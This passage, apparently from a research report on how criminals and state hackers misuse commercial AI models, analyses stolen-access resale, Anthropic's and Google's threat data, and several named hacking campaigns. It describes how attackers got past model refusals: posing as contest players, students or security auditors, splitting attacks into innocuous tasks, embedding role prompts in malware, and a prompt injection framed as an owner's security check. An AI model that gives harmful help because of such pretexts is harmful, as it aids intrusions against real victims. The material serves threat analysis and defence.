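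Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but passed the requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked rise in fake offers of Claude access on forums in the first half of 2026, as did forum members.

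People who don't want to steal keys can pool accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that registers accounts automatically, gets past sign-up checks and exploits free trials. Relay programs then combine many accounts into one service, so several people can share the cost. Each account carries only part of the traffic, so the AI company has more trouble spotting suspicious patterns, and losing one account to a ban matters little. Google saw hacking groups linked to China using or trying to use such tools, many of which are freely available and have legitimate uses.

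According to Hughes and colleagues, many forum members want these accounts simply because they run into usage limits quickly and look for cheap premium subscriptions. The same forums have an active trade in accounts and in services that help people return after a ban, much as they once did for social media.

### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139 gives the fullest public account of a business that sold stolen access to AI models along with a way around their safeguards. The details come from Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) and its announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). These are one side's allegations, though Microsoft could draw on records from its own service.

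In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. They belonged to several customers, among them companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court it didn't know exactly how the network had obtained all the keys, but said in its announcement that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources.

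Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote two programs. One gave users a simple form for requesting images, so people who couldn't code could use a stolen key. The other relayed each request to Microsoft under a stolen key and returned the image. The software could also remove the hidden label that identifies an image as AI-made.

This software helped people get past the safeguards as well as the account checks. Microsoft's service sometimes rewrites a prompt to make it safer, and the software tried to prevent this. It also showed users when the content filter had rejected a request. Microsoft alleges that this feedback helped the defendants work out what the filter would let through, a process of trial and error that needs no advanced jailbreak.

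The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to customers, often at different service levels and prices, along with detailed instructions for making prohibited content. Microsoft doesn't disclose what they charged. The four providers it named as defendants appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. One of them had a version of the relay for Google's cloud service, with what looked like stolen Google keys. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against another person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating any criminal case.

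The complaint lists seven users. Four of them made misogynistic images and sexual images of celebrities without their consent, and Microsoft says the defendants together generated thousands of harmful images. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used stolen access but did not seem to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft also alleges that the scheme was partly a way to avoid paying for the service. Seven people are not a representative sample of the customers, but these three suggest that not everyone came for forbidden images.

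The total number of customers is unknown. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Suspected members were blaming one another in messages to the lawyers at the time, so this figure could easily be wrong.

Microsoft ended the abuse it had detected by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys, and believes the abuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, which allowed it to seize a website the network relied on. Microsoft reports that members then speculated online about who the defendants were, and that some posted personal details of the company's lawyers. It named the four suppliers in February 2025.

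### Are customers paying for jailbreaks or for access?

Jailbreak prompts on their own seem to sell for very little. In Lin and colleagues' study, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which appear to have been little more than prompts, cost 10 forum tokens each. XXXGPT also relied on a jailbreak prompt, but it came as a working chatbot on GPT-3.5 and cost $90 a month, so customers were probably paying mostly for convenience and for use of the model. Free alternatives would also have kept the price of prompts down. Only three of the 182 jailbreak prompts that Lin and colleagues recovered came from the paid services.

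Criminals may have a use for jailbreaks even if prompts sell for little. Buyers have little reason to pay for a prompt that works for only a few days, but they might well pay a monthly fee to someone who keeps finding new ones. Part of the price of an "unrestricted" chatbot may therefore pay for a steady supply of jailbreaks. The most valuable jailbreaks may also not appear on open markets, because their owners have reason to keep them private.

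The evidence of demand for access to AI models is stronger, because people seek it even without a jailbreak. They ask on forums for cheap premium accounts, pool subscriptions and buy from resellers mainly for the discount. Some of these customers are criminals who want to hide their identity, but others may simply want to save money or live where the service isn't available. The size of this trade is therefore weak evidence of how many people want harmful answers.

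Current prices could help separate demand for jailbreaks from demand for plain access to a model. If sellers charged much more for a jailbroken model than for plain access to the same one, customers would be paying the difference to avoid refusals. The detailed prices from 2023 are too old to settle this. Hughes and colleagues suggest a similar test for image services, where rising prices would be a sign that safeguards were making forbidden images harder to produce.

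Stolen access and jailbreaks also make each other more useful. With a stolen key or a pool of disposable accounts, people can keep trying jailbreaks after a ban. Sellers who offer only access can therefore make jailbreaking cheaper and safer for customers who devise their own jailbreaks.

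## Which hackers misuse commercial AI models?

Forum posts and sales show what criminals want from AI, while AI companies can see how hackers use their models. The hackers in company records include government spies, extortionists, students, a political activist and a ransomware seller with little technical skill. Most of the hackers in Anthropic's largest study wanted help writing malicious software, and only a few used the model to move through a victim's network. Anthropic believes that a hacker's skill now matters much less than it did. Some of its cases support this, but its statistics are weaker evidence than they first appear.

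### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with detailed records. They summarised what each user did, then matched the methods in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' techniques under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. They recorded 13,873 actions, which involved 482 techniques and covered all 14 aims.

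These figures measure what people used Claude for, but not whether they succeeded. Someone who had Claude write malware and never deployed it counts the same as someone who infected a thousand machines with it.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. Up to 35 points depend on the user: how clear the malicious intent is, how skilled the user seems, any links to known threats, and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm. Accounts that use the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, get more of these points because both can automate actions. The last 30 depend on the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

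Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which users deserve defenders' attention. If someone with clear criminal intent builds working malware but investigators find no victim, the account might get 30 points for the user, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact. Adding these gives 60, while multiplying them gives zero, and a company that ignored the account because of the zero would miss a chance to act early.

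The researchers describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of a successful attack. A user can score highly without harming anyone.

### What the hackers wanted

Of the 832 users, 574 (69%) sought help developing offensive capabilities, and nearly all of these wanted malware. About 65% used Claude to disguise code or files, and 55% to disable or bypass security software. Only 54 users (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

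Verizon, an American telecoms company, analysed 11 months of this data in its annual report on data breaches. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon concluded that hackers were mainly using AI to automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. But according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, Verizon added that this conclusion might already be out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much stronger models since the period the data covers.

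The 54 users who moved through networks (lateral movement) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique predicted a high score as well. This is partly due to how the score is calculated, since it gives extra weight to the most harmful activities, including lateral movement.

The number of techniques a user sought help with was much less informative about risk. The median was 16. The operator behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk users had more than 30. Guru and colleagues think the difference was how the operator linked the techniques together, which let an AI agent carry out most of the attack by itself.

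The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Hackers' use of Claude also shifted slightly towards later stages of an attack. Its use for finding accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers report that more low- and medium-skilled users were working inside live networks, which previously only a small, high-risk group had done.

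### Does skill matter less than it did?

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between users' technical sophistication and the rest of their risk score, so differences in skill would account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic infers that AI can now do highly technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

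This may be true, but a weak correlation could also come from poor measurement. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. An expert who delegates everything may type the same short instruction as a beginner, and a beginner may look like an expert when using tools that Claude built. If such errors made up half the variation in the skill grades, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28.

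The choice of accounts could have a similar effect. If an account is more likely to have a detailed record when its user is either very skilled or very dangerous, the study would leave out most unskilled users who pose little danger. Skill and danger would then look less closely related than they are among all malicious users.

The score also doesn't measure whether users succeed, so it can't show that skill has stopped mattering for success. It doesn't measure uplift either, because nobody knows what these users would have managed without Claude. An expert and a beginner may both get high scores for asking Claude to work inside a network, even if only the expert can tell when Claude has made a mistake.

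Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. There was about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half of the year, and about 1.3 for every low-risk one in the second. If the hackers had not changed, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk user, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to rise to about 2.5 times its earlier level.

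That is a big improvement, but Anthropic changed its detection around the middle of the study. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes new detection systems based on the methods of a Chinese espionage operation, and the start of work on a classifier for AI-run extortion. Both would tend to catch more high-risk users. Anthropic also added ways to detect malware, which would catch many ordinary ones, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

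Better models could also have raised the scores, because part of each score depends on how much the model can contribute to the harm. In that case the danger would have grown even if the same kinds of people made the same requests. Anthropic could test the effect of detection by comparing only the accounts that its March 2025 systems would have caught. Until someone does this, the rise is good evidence that Anthropic was finding more dangerous activity, but not that unskilled hackers were becoming more dangerous.

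### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes individual operations in more detail, though the company warns that they are not typical. All the hackers it describes used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it.

The Russian espionage operator mainly sought information about Ukraine and military drones. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built. The operator also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

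This hacker was probably skilled before using Claude. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group. Claude mostly made the operator faster. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders normally hope each detection will force an attacker to spend time and money, and automatic rebuilding removes much of that burden. AI also handled much of the phishing and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while the operator stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows.

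The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

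It is harder to judge how skilled these people were. One claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If true, this suggests some skill, or at least a good tool for finding flaws. But Anthropic observes that the operators often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal and let it explore, write programs and try again until it succeeded. In these cases the model supplied knowledge as well as speed. One attack went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

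The Chinese operation involved several people, probably living in Changsha. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communications engineering. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic identifies the two students as only some of the operators, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as their work.

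Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but its purpose is not entirely clear. The group targeted about fifty organisations around the world and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its automated systems also collected public military and government documents. But Anthropic reports that the operators' hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. The operators may have been working for the state, building a reputation or developing tools to sell.

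Claude let the group do far more research. Its agents searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote programs to exploit them and tested those programs on copies of the products in a laboratory. They could keep searching while the group was away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Some of these may not have been exploitable, but the wider effort produced working attacks on several families of security and network devices.

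The French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, worked alone in the spring of 2026 and targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a dark-web search engine where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

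Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat, but it gives little independent evidence of what the hacktivist could do beforehand. The hacktivist used custom scanning software and exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. Claude helped develop and debug the WordPress exploit, so the exploit is not evidence of how much the person already knew. The case does show that one person could run a campaign and build a large data service that would previously have taken a team.

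Anthropic concludes that intent, more than sophistication, now separates state hackers from criminals and activists. The cases clearly show that AI helped all of these hackers do more work, but they are weaker evidence that it made up for a lack of skill. The Russian operator probably came from an established state group, the extortionists had links to an experienced criminal collective, and at least one of the students had professional training. Only the hacktivist might have been close to a beginner. People who were already fairly capable may have gained the most from AI.

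Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so a beginner who spent weeks with Claude and achieved nothing would probably not appear. Anthropic itself notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and that in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

One failed operation suggests some limits to what AI lets hackers do. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies stole keys from an AI company, then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days. The goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. AI made it easy to repeat an attack that had worked once, but the criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed.

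### The unskilled ransomware seller

The best evidence that AI can help an unskilled hacker is an earlier case. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a seller based in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The basic program cost $400, a full kit $800, and a tool for hiding malicious programs from security software $1,200.

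The seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix complex problems without Claude. Anthropic based this judgment partly on the seller's requests for help. The company also analysed the ransomware and found it capable. In this case, Claude seems to have replaced technical knowledge that a seller would once have needed.

But Anthropic does not report any victims of this ransomware or say how many copies the seller sold. However good the program was, a buyer would still have to break into a network and collect a ransom. The British seller's case shows that Claude could help an unskilled person make a sophisticated product, which is a smaller achievement than carrying out a successful attack.

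Other hackers in the same report had more experience. A Russian-speaking malware developer understood Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude producing them, so the developer may have been using them almost immediately. A Chinese hacker who knew several kinds of computer system used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases. Both could probably have worked without AI, but more slowly.

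The skill level of the report's most damaging criminal is harder to judge. They used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from victims. Claude chose which data to take, worked out how much victims could pay and wrote the ransom notes. But the criminal had given it a file of detailed instructions on attack methods and choosing targets. Someone who can write such a file probably knows a fair amount about hacking, unless they copied it or had an AI write it.

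### State-linked groups in Google's reports

Google's investigators see a different set of hackers because they track government-linked groups across many break-ins as well as misuse of Google's own Gemini models. The table takes its examples from Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report and from SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), which summarises the group's September 2026 report. The names are labels that security companies give to the groups they track.

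| Group | Linked to | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| UNC2814 | China | Looking for flaws in routers and file-transfer software |
| APT27 | China | Building a tool to manage a network that hides the source of attacks |
| Basin Castle | China | Researching targets, translating deceptive messages, writing malware and solving problems during break-ins |
| Ravine Castle (APT24) | China | Gathering intelligence, developing attack tools and writing propaganda |
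| Calanque Ion (APT42) | Iran | Finding email addresses, researching targets and translating |
| APT45 | North Korea | Analysing known flaws and checking ways to exploit them |
| Midnight Neptune (UNC1069) | North Korea | Supporting cryptocurrency theft |

These groups already had staff, targets and methods, and used AI mainly to do more work. APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to build a stock of attacks that, in Google's view, would have been impractical to manage without AI. Even groups with excellent programmers benefit from translation, which helps them write convincing messages in the victim's language. Google Threat Intelligence Group says hackers most often use AI for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

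The criminals in Google's reports include some experienced groups. In May 2026, Google described prominent cybercriminals who were planning to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw. An attacker with a valid username and password could use the flaw to skip the second step of a login. Google was highly confident that the hackers had used AI, because their code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating. It did not think they had used Gemini. Without a record of the hackers' conversation with the model, Google couldn't tell how much the model had helped to find the flaw.

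SecurityWeek reports that TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the tampering with LiteLLM, used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. Google sees this as a sign that AI lets smaller groups work at a scale once typical of state hackers. However, TeamPCP had already been breaking into widely used software for months, so its speed is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

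Google's reports also show hackers handing more of the work to AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. A year later, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Their tools succeeded on their own, but sacrificed stealth for speed and left obvious traces (Otto, 2026).

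If automated tools leave more traces than careful human hackers do, the people who rely on them most will be overrepresented among known cases, as careless users are. These people may also be harder to identify, because investigators have often treated sophisticated work as a sign of government involvement, and a small criminal group can now leave some of the same evidence.

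## How do hackers get past the refusals?

Hackers who misuse commercial models mostly get past refusals by lying about who they are or why they want help. They claim to be security professionals, students or players in a hacking contest, then ask for the kind of help such people really ask for. Inventing such a story takes no special technical knowledge. In the published cases, simple stories have worked better than jailbreaks copied from the internet.

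The earliest detailed account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which Google has since followed with several updates. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of spies deceived Claude. Clark's *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes what look like traces of a pretext in attacks on other companies' software. These reports mostly describe single cases, and none gives the share of malicious users who try each method, so the table shows which methods hackers have used but not which is most common.

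| Method | Known cases | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting in a public jailbreak | A "handful" of attempts on Gemini | No |
| Rewording or resending a request | Seen on Gemini, but not counted | No |
| Switching to another model | Reported in underground markets, but not counted | Unknown |
| Posing as a contestant | One group linked to China, over several weeks; possible traces from six internet addresses | Yes, for the group |
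| Posing as a student or author | One Iranian group | Unclear |
| Posing as a security professional | At least two groups linked to China | Yes, in at least one case |
| Giving the model a role to play | Two groups linked to China and two malicious programs | Unclear |
| Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts | One espionage campaign and two malicious programs | Yes, for the espionage campaign |

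### Public jailbreaks and repeated requests

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used the Gemini web app. It found no original or persistent attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. In a few cases, hackers copied a publicly available jailbreak and added a short instruction at the end, such as a basic request for ransomware. Others reworded a request or sent the same one several times. Google reports that all these attempts failed.

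One state-backed group tried two public jailbreaks. After the first, Gemini wrote code to convert data from one format to another, but refused to write the same code in a different programming language. The group used the second to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group abandoned the session.

State hackers sometimes try jailbreaks that other people have posted, although the hackers Google detected got little from them. But Google may have missed some successful attempts, because a believable story followed by a coding question may look like ordinary use, whereas a pasted jailbreak is easy to recognise.

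Hackers sometimes send similar prompts repeatedly for reasons other than retrying a refused request. The North Korean group that sent Gemini thousands of similar prompts was analysing known flaws one after another, and Google does not describe the group as trying to overcome a refusal.

There is even less evidence about hackers who take a refused request to another model. Stevens reported that underground users have software that does this automatically. One of the account-pooling relays that Google Threat Intelligence Group described combines accounts from several AI companies, which would make switching easy. However, Google gives no example of hackers using it to get around a refusal. No single company has enough data to measure how often this happens.

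### Contestants and students

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, by November 2025 a hacker linked to China had got past a refusal from Gemini by claiming to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players practise hacking by solving security puzzles or breaking into systems set up for the purpose. The hacker first asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that someone had already compromised, and Gemini replied that it would not be safe to give a detailed answer. When the hacker claimed to be in a contest, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system.

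The hacker then began many other requests with the same story, including ones about phishing, attacking particular email services and building programs to control hacked web servers. This continued for several weeks, according to Google's head of threat intelligence, Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*.

This is unusually good evidence because it includes the refusal, the lie and the answer that followed, and most evidence about jailbreaks lacks at least one of these. But it is a single comparison, and a model that refuses once may answer a reworded request for reasons other than the lie. Still, the hacker evidently thought the lie worked and kept using it. Google doesn't report how often the lie failed, but says Gemini refused some requests during this activity.

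Google also describes an Iranian group, which it calls TEMP.Zagros, that met refusals while developing its own malware. The group then claimed to be a student finishing a university project, or to be writing a paper or article about cybersecurity. Google doesn't make clear whether this worked. The group also gave Gemini a script that exposed the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

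This kind of jailbreak is hard to fix because, as Google acknowledges, the contest prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. If 1,000 people tell a model they are in a contest and ten are lying, refusing them all stops ten hackers but also turns away 990 honest users. A model can look for signs that the target is a real organisation, but a careful liar will leave those out. Google says it has since strengthened both Gemini and its classifiers against such attacks, but doesn't say how many liars they now stop or how many real contestants they block.

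### Security researchers and expert roles

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, had presented itself to Gemini as a security researcher trying out a hacking tool and told the model to act as a cybersecurity expert. The group then had Gemini analyse attack methods and test results for specific US targets. Google said this blurs the line between a routine security assessment and preparation for an attack.

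Another group linked to China, UNC2814, did something similar a few months later. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in finding flaws in compiled programs, and added a story about examining a device for weaknesses.

These prompts combine two methods that may have different effects. Claiming to be a researcher gives the model a legitimate reason to help. Telling the model to act as an expert may make it more willing to answer, but many ordinary users do this just in the hope of a better answer. Google classes expert roles as a kind of jailbreak, but its examples would support this better if they showed Gemini refusing a request without the role and then accepting it with the role, as happened in the contest case.

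Hackers seem to want better answers as well as fewer refusals. Google found some of them experimenting with a public add-on that gives a model information about more than 85,000 real security flaws, collected by a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016. The add-on helps the model analyse code more like an experienced specialist. A hacker might assign the model an expert role for the same reason.

Some malicious programs now contain prompts that give the model a role. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its code, instructed the model to act as an expert in disguising code. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the prompts included open requests for ways to evade antivirus software, so the role did little to hide the program's purpose. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, gives Gemini a harmless-sounding role to get past its safeguards. Whoever runs the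 program doesn't have to write a jailbreak, because the developer has already included one.

### Splitting up an espionage campaign

The most ambitious known deception was part of a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the case in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

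The operators claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. According to Anthropic, the operators' system also hid the purpose of each attack by dividing it into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and giving them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own.

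The two methods support each other. Penetration testers scan networks and try passwords every day, so the story explained why someone would want these tasks done. Because the work was split up, an agent handling one task had little chance to notice that the whole operation made no sense as a test. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two methods, so it is unclear from this case whether either would have been enough alone.

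Malicious programs can also split tasks as part of their normal operation. HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025, prompted Gemini to write one component, which then downloaded and ran other malware. Google says the prompt was not malicious in itself and would be unlikely to seem malicious to someone who didn't know about the rest of the program. PROMPTSPY likewise prompts Gemini to work out the positions of buttons on a phone screen, which a model has little reason to refuse, and then uses the answers to operate the victim's phone.

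Whether HONESTCUE's prompt counts as a jailbreak is debatable, because it didn't need a false story to get Gemini to comply. A model's refusal depends on the information it is given, and here the harm lay outside the prompt. A company that examines many requests together has a better chance of working out their purpose, provided it can link the accounts they come from.

Dividing up an attack may also be getting easier. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of hacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free hacking programs reproduce much of the system GTG-1002 built. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks that coordinate several AI agents. Someone who downloads a framework that divides up the work may never have to think about how to hide the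 attack's purpose from the model.

### Traces of a pretext in attack traffic

Clark, who directs threat research at the security vendor Sysdig, started from attacks rather than prompts. In early June 2026, Sysdig's honeypots recorded a hacker attacking five programs within 18 hours. Four were components of AI systems, and the fifth converted documents. The hacker also extracted a cloud access key and tried to use it to reach AI models on Amazon's service.

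A program that visits a website usually sends a line of text identifying itself, and hackers often make this line look like it came from an ordinary browser. In most of these attacks, the line instead carried a label, typically made up of the abbreviation for a capture-the-flag contest, the name of the targeted program and the number of the flaw. The hacker also created six accounts with passwords that mentioned a contest. Over about a month, Sysdig found similar labels in attacks from other addresses, including in the names of an API key and a cloud session.

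Clark argues that a human would have no reason to write such labels, because they do nothing for the attack and make it easier to block. But a coding assistant often names things after words in the request. If a hacker asks for an attack on a particular flaw and says it is for a contest, the assistant may mention the flaw and the contest in its names. The hacker then uses the code without editing it. Some labels named what the attack was meant to steal or read, as a programmer might name a file.

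This is good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence of a jailbreak. Clark acknowledges that Sysdig never saw the prompts. It also couldn't see whether a model had refused a plain request first, so the contest story may have been unnecessary. A model could also have added the contest label itself, since public examples of hacking code often come from contests. If the hackers used an uncensored model, there would have been no refusal to get past.

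The labels might also have been meant for defenders. Clark accepts that this may have been part of their purpose, but not all of it, because they didn't change how Sysdig classified the attacks. But the hackers wouldn't have known that. Clark also reports that the labels misled AI tools used to analyse the traffic into treating it as harmless, which would be a good reason to include them. This explains the labels in passwords and session names less well, although an AI tool might read those too.

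Sysdig counts ten internet addresses and several independent hackers. The labels Clark published from six of those addresses mention a contest. Two of the six addresses are nearly identical and could belong to the same person. The published labels from the other four contain only terms such as "scanner" or "detector", which legitimate security tools also use.

Two other addresses sent exactly the same label to the same program. Clark considers whether the hackers were working together, had the same tool, or had separately given a model similar prompts. Clark prefers the last explanation, but a shared tool or a single team seems more likely because the two addresses later used identical labels against three more programs. Even if separate conversations had a one-in-ten chance of producing the same label, the labels would match on all four programs only once in 10,000 times. Somebody might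 still have deceived a model into producing a shared tool, but that would be one deception instead of two.

Researchers could test Clark's case by giving several models the same harmless programming tasks, with and without a contest story, and counting how often contest labels appear in the code. If the labels almost never appeared without the story, their presence in the hackers' code would be strong evidence that the hackers had typed one. To find out whether the story overcame a refusal, researchers would also need to test requests like the hackers' without it.

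Even with these doubts, Sysdig's finding adds some support to Google's. It points to the same pretext through a different kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on an AI company recognising a malicious account. It can't show how common the pretext is, because hackers who clean up their code, or whose models generate plainer names, would leave no such trace.

The honeypots also recorded an attacker using a similar story against a victim's AI agent. The attacker presented a harmful command as a security check by the software's owner, adapting the wording of a harmless demonstration in a public security notice. This was a prompt injection because the model belonged to the victim, but it relied on the same idea that a model is more likely to do something dangerous when the work sounds authorised.

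### Weak attackers or easy lies?

An appendix to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report lists false stories and expert roles as ways to steer models past their safeguards. Google also wrote that hackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" for bypassing the core security logic of frontier models. That statement doesn't show that refusals were holding, because it comes from a passage about attacks on AI systems themselves, where Google explains that criminals were tampering with the software around the models instead.

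Google made a similar distinction in February, when it said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state-backed and propaganda groups it tracks. It caught the hacker with the contest story that same year, so it evidently doesn't count a pretext as a direct attack. Its statements could therefore be true even if hackers often get answers that the model should have refused.

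The lack of sophisticated jailbreaks could mean that these hackers don't know how to make them. The January 2025 cases fit this explanation, since the hackers relied on other people's prompts, and at least one group gave up quickly when those prompts failed. It could equally mean that simpler methods worked and they had no reason to try, in which case we can't tell whether they have the skill. GTG-1002 ran an elaborate operation with a false job description and a way of dividing up the work, so it would have gained little from spending months on a cleverer jailbreak.

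Google's records are better evidence than most on this point because Google identifies state-backed groups' accounts partly by their servers and other technical signs, so it can find them even when the prompts look innocent. If these groups had regularly used strange computer-generated text against Gemini, Google would probably have noticed. But the groups could keep their best methods for accounts that Google hasn't connected to them, or use another company's model.

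The best way to tell the explanations apart is to see what hackers do when simple lies stop working. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says the model refused its attempts to create prohibited hacking capabilities. Google doesn't describe the group responding with a more advanced jailbreak, but says it used Gemini to fix its code, do research and build a tool for checking software for flaws. The group may have found this help useful enough without a jailbreak.

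## Do terrorists and people seeking weapons use jailbreaks?

Some do. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told a Cambridge researcher that foreign trainers had taught their commanders to get past chatbots' refusals. Anthropic has banned weapons developers who hid the purpose of their work from Claude. But many of the requests in these cases were too ordinary to need a jailbreak, and the public records of attackers who acted alone mostly show plain questions.

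### The Boko Haram interviews

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a field study of how an active terrorist group uses AI. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose last involvement was in 2024. They came from the movement's two rival factions: ISWAP, aligned with Islamic State (ISIS), and JAS.

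Former members of jihadist groups rarely talk to researchers. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade and still needed a lot of time to build trust with the interviewees. That trust probably made them more candid, but the study covers only people who survived, left the group and were willing to talk.

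With about two interviews per person, a researcher can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The rivalry between the factions also makes it possible to partly check their accounts against each other. Former members of both described AI training and dedicated AI units, although the training came through different jihadist contacts. Rivals had little reason to agree on a story in advance, but they may have heard the same rumours or talked to one another after leaving.

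### Trainers, laptops and AI units

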